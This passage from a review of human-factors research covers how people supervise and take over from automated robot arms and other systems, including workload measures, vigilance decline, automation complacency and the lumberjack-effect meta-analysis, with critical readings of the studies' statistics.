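### Steering and supervising the same arm

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, asked 16 people in their twenties to move rocks with a simulated arm in virtual reality. In one mode they steered the arm with a joystick. In the other they looked at a rock and pressed a button to confirm, and the arm picked it up. They chose the destination the same way. Each person completed six trials in each mode, with three rocks per trial.

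Supervised handling took 18.4 seconds per rock, compared with 47.7 seconds for steering. Nearly three-quarters of the time saved came from grasping. The average raw NASA-TLX workload score was 18.3 for supervising and 32.5 for steering, a difference of about 14 points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 24.1). Participants rated each mode once, after all 12 trials, so they were comparing the two modes from memory after using them in mixed order.

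People steering placed rocks more precisely when the target was small. On a 10 cm square, they left rocks an average of 2.4 cm from the centre, compared with 4.1 cm for the supervised arm. The supervised arm failed to place 18 of 144 rocks properly, twice as many as the people steering. When the target was the whole 30 cm platform, neither mode had any failures, and the supervised arm placed rocks slightly closer to the centre.

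A person steering the arm can keep correcting its position until the moment of release. The supervised arm went to the point the person had been looking at when she pressed the button, and dropped the rock from 5 cm above the surface. He and colleagues suggest that errors in estimating gaze and in the arm's own movements both contributed. They propose letting the operator take over for the final alignment. This would also suit placing a can in a narrow slot, although the operator would then be taking over at the hardest part of the job.

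In some trials, participants also had to press the right button whenever a sound played, which happened every 8 to 15 seconds. When the target was the whole platform, routine alerts slowed the people steering by 12% and emergency alerts by 20%, but slowed supervised handling by only 2% and 7%. This advantage nearly disappeared when precise placement coincided with emergency alerts. Participants answered the alerts about equally well in both modes. In most conditions, then, supervising left people with more attention to spare.

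People steering the arm spent 32% of the time looking at its gripper end, while those supervising it spent 8% and looked more at the platform. He and colleagues see this as a shift from following the arm's movement to supervising its outcome. This is a sensible way to watch a reliable arm, but someone looking at the shelf could miss a can slipping in the gripper. We cannot tell from the experiment how often that would happen, because the simulator gave the arm the exact position of every rock, and the researchers ended and repeated any attempt in which the arm reached the limit of a joint.

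Supervision in this experiment was also active, with participants choosing a rock or a destination about once every nine seconds. In Endsley and Kaber's terms, they still selected the plan, and the arm worked out only how to execute it. Someone watching a robot sort waste by itself would have much less to do.

In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026) tested a mode closer to passive watching. Twenty people in Bristol used a real robot arm in Genoa to wipe a surface as if taking a contamination swab. They controlled it with a joystick, with a touchscreen and in a supervised mode where one click made the arm play back the whole movement. NASA-TLX workload scores averaged 52 for the joystick, 43 for the touchscreen and 31 for playback.

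Switching from the joystick to the touchscreen accounts for nine of the 21 points between joystick and playback, although people using the touchscreen were still steering. It also cut the median time from 5.4 minutes to 2.5. A site that compares a supervised robot only with an awkward joystick may credit autonomy with an improvement that a better controller could have provided. García Cárdenas and colleagues included playback as a lower bound on mental load and do not propose it for real work, since it requires a task that is fully known in advance and does not change.

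People who clicked once and watched an arm in Genoa gave a NASA-TLX workload score of 31, and people who steered the simulated lunar arm gave 32.5. These similar scores don't show that the two jobs are equally demanding, because the participants, equipment and tasks all differed, and people probably rate a task against the others they have just done. NASA-TLX scores are most useful for comparisons within a single experiment.

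### Reading workload from the movement of the arm

Questionnaires interrupt the work, so engineers would like to measure workload during the task and have the robot offer help when the workload gets too high. Odoh, Landowska and colleagues (2024), in *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment*, looked for a suitable signal. The UK Atomic Energy Authority lists the study in its 2025 publications as *Control Degradation Outperforms Physiological Measures in Indicating Workload Levels During Robotic Teleoperation*.

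Thirty-five people moved a robot arm by hand while an identical arm behind a curtain copied it. Watching through two cameras, they guided a ring back and forth along a straight wire and tried not to let the two touch. Meanwhile, they listened to a series of digits and said whether each matched the one they had heard one, two or three places earlier. In the easiest version, they said "yes" to every digit. They also did the digit task with their hands resting on the bench. Each trial lasted 60 seconds and the session about an hour. Throughout the session, the researchers recorded skin conductance, pulse and blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

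The participants rated their workload aloud from 1 to 5, because stopping for NASA-TLX would have taken them away from the arm and disrupted the recordings. The ratings rose with the difficulty of the digit task, so the experiment varied workload as intended. The arm's average speed fell from 3.6 cm per second in the easiest version to 3.0 in the hardest, and its average power fell by a quarter. Skin conductance and pulse differed slightly between steering and resting, but did not change significantly with the difficulty of the digit task. Odoh and colleagues conclude that the arm's performance is the most promising basis for measuring workload during teleoperation.

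The term "control degradation" is slightly misleading. People slowed down, perhaps to protect their accuracy, but the ring did not touch the wire significantly more often and the arm moved just as smoothly. The fall in power is not independent evidence of worse control, since power depends on how fast the joints move.

Arm speed is also a rather weak warning signal. If speeds are normally distributed with the spread that Odoh and colleagues report, the arm will be faster in a random trial from the easiest condition than in one from the hardest only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A system that had learned each operator's usual speed would probably do better.

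The case against the physiological measures is weaker than the study's title suggests. The published formula for pulse variability averages the time between beats, so it measures pulse rate rather than variability. The formula for skin conductance subtracts each trial's average from that trial's readings and then averages the results. This always gives zero, so the researchers must have calculated something else. In the swabbing experiment, by contrast, García Cárdenas and colleagues found fewer peaks in skin conductance as the robot did more of the work.

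None of this helps much once the operator stops steering. An autonomous arm's speed depends on its software, so it stays the same whether the supervisor is overloaded, bored or asleep. Odoh and colleagues had no arm movements to analyse in the trials where people rested their hands.

A supervisor who approves each grasp still produces a record of how long she takes and how often she refuses. This record would be hard to interpret because quick approvals could come from an expert who sees at once that a grasp is sound or from someone who has stopped looking. A manager could instead add a second task, such as answering alerts, and measure how well she does it. But people miss more failures of an automated system when they have other tasks, so the added task could make her supervision worse.

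Physiological measures do not depend on control inputs, so they are more attractive for assessing supervisors than for assessing people who are steering. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations to Variations in the Type of Task Demand* describes an experiment in which 22 nuclear power plant operators managed a simulated large accident from a control room. Their heart measurements changed as workload rose and agreed with their NASA-TLX ratings. However, operators dealing with an accident are very busy. It is harder to recognise someone who is doing too little, because a calm pulse could mean that she is comfortably alert or that she is not paying attention.

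### From a lower score to a lighter burden

In short, active jobs, supervising a robot is probably less work than operating it directly, but this finding may not extend to other kinds of work. A person who has to move twenty known objects to roughly the right place will find the job easier if she can point at them and let the robot arm move them.

The inference is much weaker for a full shift. Each participant in the lunar experiment supervised the handling of 18 rocks at about 18 seconds each, which comes to roughly five and a half minutes, or just over 1% of an eight-hour shift. In Mackworth's work, which Bainbridge cited, watchers' attention became unreliable after about half an hour, and people often find long periods of monitoring stressful. Five and a half minutes, broken up by joystick trials, is too short for either problem to appear.

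In *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a NASA memorandum, Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017) warn that monitoring can demand more than manual control. Automation may replace physical work with mental work and add new tasks, such as finding out why the automation failed. It can also leave operators with too little to do for long periods, which encourages complacency. A supervisor's low workload score may therefore be a warning sign. Hooey and colleagues add that researchers still find it hard to define objectively where a suitable workload ends and underload begins.

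Ratings given at the end of a shift could also miss its worst moments. *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery* makes this point about surgeons, whose workload varies during an operation but who usually fill in the questionnaire afterwards. Suppose a supervisor's workload is 15 for almost all of an eight-hour shift and 90 during a ten-minute takeover. Her average for the shift is about 17. A manager who saw only this average would think her job was very easy, even though those ten minutes may be the main reason the site employs her.

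The performance scale has another problem. A supervisor who misses an intermediate-level item in the low-level bin doesn't know she missed it, so she will probably report that the shift went well, which lowers her workload score. Ratings and results can disagree even when people are actively controlling a robot. In *A Methodology to Assess the Human Factors Associated with Lunar Teleoperated Assembly* (2020), people took 27% longer to assemble something remotely than on the spot, but their ratings of workload and situation awareness did not match their performance. The researchers questioned whether the questionnaires were valid for this kind of work.

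A better test would have the same operators work full shifts, steering on some days and supervising on others, with a few planted faults. Operators would rate their workload during the shift as well as at the end, and researchers would count the faults they missed. Researchers would also need to keep the number of robots per operator constant. A site that sees a low workload score may fill the spare time by giving each operator more robots, and a score from people supervising one robot is a poor guide to the burden of supervising four.

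## Experiments on attention during long monitoring

Five minutes of supervising a robot arm is hardly long enough to get bored. To study attention over longer periods, psychologists have asked people to keep watch for an hour or more and counted what they missed. In the best-known experiment, published by Norman Mackworth in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours, one small step per second. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened occasionally. They missed about one double step in six during the first half hour and just over a quarter after that.

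Mackworth was interested in radar operators, who had to spot faint signals that soon disappeared. Supervising a robot differs in that an item in the wrong bin stays there, and the supervisor probably also has a phone, paperwork and colleagues to deal with. Later experiments come closer to this job by giving people an automated system to oversee, but several provide less information about what people missed.

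### Four hours with four vehicles

In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 30 people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched a map for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Software did most of the planning, while the person chose places to search, identified targets and approved plans and missile launches. There were only four targets, and one became detectable each hour.

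The mission required human input about 1.9% of the time, or four and a half minutes in four hours. Participants sat three to a room, with snacks, magazines and a second screen for browsing the web. Hart filmed them and classified their behavior. On average, they gave the simulation their undivided attention for 34% of the time, did something else while keeping an eye on it for 22%, and ignored it for 44%, or about an hour and three-quarters. Undivided attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

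Hart's result shows that people watched less, but one new target an hour is too few to tell whether they also became worse at detecting things while they watched. People who paid more attention tended to do better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and just short of statistical significance.

The participants also made work for themselves, staying busy for 11.4% of the time, about six times as much as the mission required. Hart set the software to ask for approval every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group, but all three groups were about equally busy. Busier people found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking, which the software did largely by itself. Hart thinks their interventions delayed the software, although people may also have intervened more because their vehicles were losing targets. If Hart is right,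 a bored supervisor could make a sorting robot perform worse by adjusting things that were working well.

Hart examined the eight best performers. The winner, a 19-year-old student, gave the simulation her undivided attention for 75% of the session. The runner-up spent about two hours debating politics with another participant, but he turned back to his screen about every 86 seconds. The woman he debated looked at her own laptop when he turned away, and she did not make the top eight. Two of the eight ignored the simulation about 70% of the time. Hart concludes that distraction need not hurt performance if people switch back often enough. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only eight people, selected after the results were known.

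Switching back and forth also works better for slow problems than for fast ones. Suppose a supervisor looks at her robot for 20 seconds in every 86. She will see any problem that stays visible for at least 66 seconds, but only about 35% of those visible for 10 seconds. She could safely track this way how full a bin is, but she would probably miss a can slipping from a gripper.

Low workload produced both very good and very bad results. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, while five destroyed neither. At a site handling plutonium, those five would matter more than the average performance.

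People also differ in how easily they get distracted. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tested nine MIT students in a similar simulation over two four-hour sessions. These students ignored the simulation only 12% of the time. Most had scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom, and they earned more per session than Hart's participants, which may have helped. Even so, they paid less attention in the second session than in the first, and several said they could monitor less closely and still feel they were doing well. Operators who have worked many shifts could easily feel the same.

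### Machines that fail at a steady rate

People may also watch a machine less closely when it behaves predictably. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), which reports two experiments with 40 people and a simple flight simulation. In one experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software checked a set of gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the software missed.

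Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an experiment with this design in more detail. Twenty-four adults worked through twelve ten-minute blocks, each with 16 malfunctions. For the constant group, the software caught the same number in every block, 14 for half the participants and 9 for the other half. For the variable group, it alternated between 14 and 9. Both groups therefore had the same number left to catch on average, with ten seconds to catch each one.

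Both groups had caught most malfunctions when they did the whole job by hand. With the software running, the variable group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in every later block. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

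Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 14 malfunctions or 9. The software's steadiness seems to have mattered more than its detection rate. This is awkward for engineers, who usually want robots to perform steadily.

The result may not apply to every supervisor. The researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so those who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. In the other 1993 experiment, participants only had to monitor, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied. However, the sessions lasted only 30 minutes.

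The software was also much less reliable than managers of a nuclear site would want, since even the better version missed one malfunction in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could still limit performance if automation were between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test this.

### Checking the machine's classifications

A two-hour experiment in Florida, in which 131 psychology students supervised four simulated drones, came closer to the job of checking a sorting robot. In one task, software marked suspected enemy tanks in an image, and the students had to decide whether the marking was correct. It was correct 60% of the time for one group and 87% for the other.

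With the less reliable software, students' accuracy held up fairly well for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Accuracy declined less with the more reliable software. On an easier task, counting diamonds on a map, accuracy in the second hour was mostly close to its starting level. The results fluctuated between 15-minute periods, perhaps because each period had only seven to nine images of each kind, so a few hard ones could shift the average.

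The late recovery suggests that the students were not simply exhausted. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, so they may have made a final effort. A supervisor might also make a final effort near the end of a shift, but that would not help with a fault that occurs mid-shift.

The students also became less willing to accept the software's recommendations about tanks, even when 87% of the recommendations were correct. Complacency would have led them to accept more. After long monitoring, supervisors may therefore reject good decisions as well as miss bad ones. At a sorting plant, each needless rejection would mean extra handling of hazardous material.

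### What people think about while they watch

In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) asked people what they were thinking about, whereas the experiments described so far recorded what people did. Sixteen people who were new to the task supervised a simulated drone as it steered around obstacles, in two 50-minute sessions on different days. The autopilot turned the wrong way at 27 of 67 groups of obstacles in one session and at 5 in the other. About every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen about where the person's attention had just been.

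| Minutes into the session | Thinking about something unrelated | Thinking about the task in general, such as their own performance | Focused on the task, or distracted by something external |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| 10–20 | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| 20–30 | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| 30–40 | 38% | 24% | 39% |
| 40–50 | 47% | 33% | 20% |

External distractions such as noise made up about 3% of the answers, so nearly everything in the last column is focused attention. In the final ten minutes, people were focused on the drone's actions less than a fifth of the time, on average, but this varied widely between people.

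Gouraud and colleagues found that people trusted the autopilot more when it was reliable but were no more likely to think about unrelated things, although the researchers had expected their minds to wander more. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers suggest that complacency may take longer than an hour to develop in novices. Still, the result is some evidence that mind-wandering and complacency have different causes. Showing a supervisor how often her robot fails might make her trust it less without stopping her mind from wandering.

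The participants still caught most of the autopilot's mistakes, 87% in the unreliable session and 92% in the reliable one. (The published text swaps these figures between sessions, which would mean people detected 23 mistakes in a session that had only 5.) It helped that they had to click to acknowledge every manoeuvre, which kept them involved, and that an orange circle appeared when the drone got too close to an obstacle. A supervisor would get no such warning if a robot put scrap in the wrong bin.

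In the ten seconds before people reported unrelated thoughts, their pupils were slightly smaller and they blinked more. When they reported such thoughts, they also rated the task as less demanding. A supervisor may therefore say her job is easy because she has stopped paying attention.

### Eye movements that separate two kinds of inattention

A camera that could recognise inattention would be useful, because a supervisor who only watches gives few other signs of it. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish a person who has disengaged during a quiet spell from one whose alertness has declined over the whole session. Twelve volunteers watched four changing values on a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. When one value changed markedly, they had to say whether the autopilot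 had followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, so the researchers could separate the effect of a long wait from that of time on the task.

After a long wait, people moved their eyes less and looked at each spot for longer. As the session went on, though, they looked at each spot for less time, and they blinked more often and for longer. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, but this result became uncertain when the researchers allowed for people changing at different rates.

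People responded more slowly after long waits. In the fitted model, they took about a quarter of a second longer to respond after the longest waits than after the shortest. That would rarely matter to someone checking waste, but it might to someone stopping a moving robot arm. The researchers found no convincing change in speed or accuracy over the 90 minutes.

However, they left out every trial in which a person gave no response, which they put at about 10% of the total. The results therefore can't show whether people missed more changes in the second half, even though vigilance researchers usually count missed signals.

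Software that used the eye measurements to predict whether a response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is too inaccurate for a site to use in deciding when an individual supervisor needs relief. Brain activity is not easy to interpret either. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity in 18 people supervising an error-prone autopilot. They expected alpha waves, a slow rhythm associated with reduced attention, to increase over time, but early alpha activity was lower at the end of the experiment.

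### Whether watching is stressful

The psychologist Joel Warm argued for much of his career that monitoring is hard work, including in 2008 with Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews. People who do demanding vigilance tasks tend to report a high workload, more distress and less engagement afterwards. In one experiment, people spent an hour watching a screen for changes in the symbols on a map. Their distress rose by nearly one standard deviation, which is a large increase for such a sedentary task.

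As Warm's account predicts, performance also declines more steeply on more demanding tasks, according to research cited in *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* (Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019). People respond more slowly and miss more signals when the signals are harder to see or a second task is added, and they perform better with clearer signals and warnings.

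The Florida students fit this account less well. Their engagement fell sharply over two hours, by about 1.3 standard deviations, but they became no more distressed, and their average NASA-TLX workload scores were only 32 and 40 out of 100. Their accuracy still declined on the harder task. Monitoring performance can therefore decline without noticeable stress, so a manager who relied on complaints of stress would miss the decline.

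Paying close attention may feel like work even when there is little to do. In Hart's experiment, only two of the eight best performers described themselves as busy. Of the top three, these two had given the simulation the most undivided attention, though the mission had required under 2% of the winner's time. Other participants could make the afternoon easier by reading or talking, but an operator forbidden to do either would have to keep up the effort or let her mind wander.

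### Do real watchers do better?

Most people in vigilance experiments have little reason to care about the result. They watch a dull display for a researcher they may never meet again, and nobody gets hurt if they miss something. Real operators can stretch, talk to colleagues and switch between tasks, and they are accountable for their mistakes. The psychologist Peter Hancock attributes much of the decline in vigilance to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and give them little control over what they do.

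Some evidence supports this objection. In one simulated drone task, people became worse at detecting threats over about half an hour. In a follow-up where participants could destroy the threats they detected, the decline disappeared. The Florida students' decline began later than in most laboratory experiments, where it usually happens within the first half hour. Their recovery at the end suggests that motivation helps.

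Warm replied that automation makes real jobs more like laboratory tasks, because operators do less and watch more. On this view, better displays will not remove the problem. Researchers have also found declines in tasks closer to real work, including detecting cyber intrusions, operating partly automated trains and controlling industrial processes. A person who supervises a line of automated gloveboxes may have less control over events than Hart's participants, who chose where to search.

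An informal break, such as a ten-minute chat, may leave a supervisor more alert, but nobody watches the robot during it unless a colleague takes over. Hart's participants could talk, eat and read whenever they liked, and the best performer stood to win a $250 gift card, but their attention to the simulation still declined.

Simple laboratory tasks are probably a poor guide to how soon attention declines and by how much, but that doesn't give much reason to expect no decline at all. Real operators have better reasons to care than student participants do, but after months without a fault, those reasons may have little effect on a quiet night shift.

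Very little of this evidence comes from trained operators doing realistic work. Some of Hart's participants had military experience, but they needed a tutorial and practice with the simulation. The other experiments on supervising automation used students or other volunteers, and none involved a robot handling hazardous material.

Sturman and colleagues studied 38 qualified controllers of Australian power networks, who had an average of nearly nine years' experience, during two 20-minute periods of an ordinary working day. The controllers had also taken tests of how well they used cues, such as a pattern of failed circuit breakers that points to a particular fault. Those who used cues well showed smaller increases in blood oxygen at the front of the brain than the others, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower mental load. Eye movements did not differ significantly between the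 two groups.

This study suggests that experience can make watching less tiring if it teaches people what to look for. A former teleoperator may recognise a bad grasp at a glance, whereas someone who has only ever supervised the robot may have to study each grasp, and so find the same shift harder work. The study does not show how many faults the controllers missed, and 20 minutes is too short to show what happens over a shift.

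## Experiments on taking over when the automation fails

A supervisor who notices that a robot has malfunctioned still has to fix the problem. Experimenters study this by letting people work with an automated system, making it fail, and measuring how well those people do the job themselves. Most have used simple, invented tasks, but one team used the inspection of plutonium containers.

### The plutonium-container experiment

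In 2000, David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Mica Endsley reported an experiment in which ten students worked with a simulated robot that inspected containers of plutonium. Each student spent about 15 hours with the robot across five levels of automation, an average of roughly three hours per level.

The levels ran from manual control to full automation. They included batch processing, where the student made the decisions and the computer carried them out, and supervisory control, where the student watched and could intervene. Under full automation, the student had no part in the job until the automation failed.

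Kaber, Onal and Endsley measured how long the work took, how often the robot hit something, how heavy the workload felt and how quickly students recovered from failures. They also measured situation awareness, scoring perception, understanding and prediction separately.

While the automation worked, students worked faster and had a lower workload at higher levels of automation. Collisions, however, were most frequent at the two extremes, manual steering and full automation. The collisions under full automation are harder to explain than those under manual steering, but one possibility is that students drove badly when they had to take over.

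Students took longer to recover after full automation than after batch processing or supervisory control. This is the out-of-the-loop problem in a task close to real remote handling. But supervisory control is almost as highly automated, and the person only shares the monitoring and can intervene. If that role explains the faster recovery, an operator who has to watch a sorting robot may be much better prepared to take over than one who waits in another room for a call.

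Only the predictive part of situation awareness differed reliably between levels, and it rose with workload (r = 0.76, or about 58% shared variance). Students who had more to do were better at predicting what would happen next, as an operator must do to see that a can will tip when the arm lifts it. The correlation doesn't show that every kind of extra work would help. Planning the robot's next move requires a person to think ahead, but filling in a form would raise her workload without giving her any information about the can.

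Pop-up messages announced the failures in the experiment, which made taking over easier than it might be on a real site. In a real takeover, the operator has to notice the problem, work out what it is and then act. The experiment therefore tested recovery but not unaided detection. A supervisor gets similar help when a robot stops and displays an error, but not when it sorts an item wrongly.

Manual control also always came first, so students knew the task and the simulator better by the time they reached the automated levels. Some of the apparent benefit of automation may therefore come from practice. This does not affect the comparison of full automation with batch processing and supervisory control, since all three came later.

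An experiment with only ten people, even if it compares each person's results across conditions, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about as large as its standard deviation across people. Full automation may therefore have harmed perception and understanding too, without the experiment detecting it. The published account also includes a statement that manual control gave shorter times, which contradicts its other results and is probably a mistake.

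Fifteen hours is long for an experiment but shorter than two working shifts. All the students had steered the robot recently when they took over, so the results concern the effect of having just been watching rather than the loss of skill after months without practice.

### The same problem in simpler tasks

Endsley had already found slower recovery in 1995, when she and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and the delays were associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the cause was the change from working out an answer to passively receiving one. People did better when the program left part of the decision to them.

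Workload did not differ reliably between levels of automation in that experiment, but awareness fell as automation increased. In the plutonium experiment, workload and awareness fell together. If people can lose awareness while feeling just as busy, their role in making decisions probably matters more than how much work they have. An acceptable workload score would then not show that a site's operators are ready to take over.

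Experiments with very short spells of automation have found less of an effect. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. Together, the students covered all ten levels in Endsley and Kaber's scheme. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation handed control back three times, for a minute each time. A 1999 report of what appears to be the same experiment shows almost no relation between the level of automation and performance in those minutes. However, the students had never been without control for more than a few minutes, which may be too short a time to lose track of the boxes.

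Students in the experiment dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out, as in action support and batch processing. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated the plans together. Kaber and Endsley suggest that sharing the planning overloaded the students. An operator who has to think of alternatives to a grasp proposed by software could have the same difficulty.

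### Pooling 18 experiments

Individual experiments like these are small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis to test what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The idea is that more automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails.

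The systems in each experiment were ranked by degree of automation, which is higher when a system does more at any stage of the work or adds a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a waste-sorting line, for example, sensors might scan an item, software might identify it as intermediate-level waste and select a bin, and an arm might move it.

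For each outcome, they then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of systems in an experiment. It is +1 if the outcome was higher with more automation in every pair, and −1 if it was lower in every pair. With three systems there are three pairs, so if people performed worse with more automation in two pairs and better in one, the correlation is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33. If an experiment found no significant difference between two systems, they counted that pair as a tie.

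| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation | Plutonium containers (2000) | Endsley and Kiris (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | +0.32 | No result |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | −0.41 | −0.84 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | −0.63 | −0.84 |

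The averages are all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the results "fairly conclusively confirm" it, but the evidence that more automation makes recovery worse is weaker than that. Of the nine experiments that tested recovery, five found it was worse with more automation, three found essentially no relation and one found a modest improvement. The published test gives p = 0.03, but it is one-sided, so it checks only for a harmful effect. A two-sided test of the same results gives about 0.06. Harm is still the best guess, but the experiments were small and their results too mixed to be conclusive.

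The workload result is less certain. The published p-value is 0.056, but the published test statistic gives about 0.11, so the p-value seems to have been halved one time too many. In two of the 12 experiments, workload rose strongly with automation.

The correlations also don't measure how much worse people did. The correlation would be −1 whether recovery always took one second longer or always took ten minutes longer at the higher level. A one-second delay would be harmless if the arm had stopped safely, and a ten-minute delay might be too, but either would be too long if the robot were dropping a can.

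Onnasch and colleagues' most practical suggestion is that failures do much more harm when automation chooses actions than when it only analyses information. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. On a sorting line, software that identifies the item and leaves the operator to choose a bin would therefore be much safer when it fails than software that also chooses the bin.

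That figure is less impressive than it looks because, according to the meta-analysis's table of individual results, only two of the six experiments tested performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team conducted both. The plutonium experiment also fits the idea poorly, since students recovered faster after supervisory control than after full automation, even though the computer chooses the actions under both. Leaving people to choose actions may well keep them involved, but two experiments are weak evidence for treating that choice as the dividing line.

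The meta-analysis included early results from a second robot-arm experiment, *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, which simulated routine and off-nominal scenarios. In every comparison, more automation went with better routine performance, lower workload and poorer situation awareness. The meta-analysis has no figure from this experiment for performance after a breakdown, so the plutonium experiment is the only one in the recovery results that involved remote handling.

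The effects of autonomy can also differ between people. *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) studied people who managed a simulated convoy and looked for targets while software helped to plan routes. More autonomy improved performance and reduced workload overall, but people with high spatial ability did worse at the highest level, while those with low spatial ability kept improving. A site that used spatial tests to choose operators who could take over from a robot might therefore select the people whom high autonomy helps least while it is working. The study examined multitasking, so it does not show which group would recover better from a failure.

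### Professional operators in nuclear simulators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Nuclear operators have training, colleagues and written procedures that the students lacked. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to such operators. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four older studies from nuclear control-room simulators and did not find the expected harm.

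Jamieson and Skraaning's best test, which they report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), dates from 2002. Licensed crews in a full-scale simulator carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system, software that guides operators through the steps. In some scenarios a valve failed to close. Situation awareness increased with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would decrease. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

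The increase in awareness is statistically borderline. The 2018 slides report F(3,63) = 2.68 and p = 0.05, but the exact p-value for that statistic is about 0.054. They also report an effect size of 0.30, but the formula that reproduces their other two effect sizes gives about 0.11 for this one. It is safer to conclude that awareness did not obviously get worse.

In their own ratings, however, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, and this result was statistically much stronger (F(3,63) = 5.12). Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that the ratings support the lumberjack effect but give more weight to performance, which did not change. The operators may have felt detached but coped anyway, perhaps because they worked as a crew. Or the performance measures may have missed a real difference that the operators could feel.

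Another experiment from 2002, in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance when the automation failed, situation awareness or workload. The gain in routine work fits the predicted trade-off, and the lack of harm during failures is only weak evidence against it. The published statistics imply six participants if each used every version of the software, or 13 if each used only one. Using the software was optional, and participants worked alone rather than in crews. The slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

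A 2009 study tested much more ambitious automation, which took a simulated reactor from cold start-up to 50% power while operators helped when systems failed. The operators had never used automation with this much control over a plant. Researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening, using measures of performance and awareness, video, interviews and a button that an expert pressed when a crew seemed out of the loop. They marked 17 events as probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators seemed to be in the loop. After examining the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

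This study is closer than the others to supervising an autonomous robot, because the machine did the work and people dealt with the exceptions. But the researchers compared displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, and did not vary the degree of automation. No crews did the same start-up by hand, so the results cannot show whether the high automation made recovery somewhat slower. The study is better evidence against frequent, severe breakdowns in performance than against a moderate decline.

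The fourth study led Jamieson and Skraaning to question the idea of levels of automation altogether. In 1998, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this classification against the simulator's records, which showed how often and for how long automatic controllers, protection systems and programs had been active, and how often operators had taken over from them by hand. Depending on how they combined these measures, they could justify almost any classification.

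A nuclear site would have the same trouble assigning a level of automation to a robot that switches between teleoperation and autonomy during a job. The site could measure the level by the share of time the robot acts alone, the number of decisions it makes or the number of times a person corrects it. A robot that runs alone for most of a shift but asks a person to approve every cut would rank high by the first measure and low by the other two. This is a good reason not to rely on a single level when predicting how well an operator will take over, but it does not show that taking over is easy.

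### What has to fail

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to the experiment with licensed crews in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation. Their main objection is that the experiment didn't test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation stops working or gives bad advice. A valve failed, but the procedure software kept working, and more help from working software could easily make a crew better at dealing with a stuck valve.

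This objection seems right to me­asure the experiment against, because the two kinds of failure leave people in very different positions.

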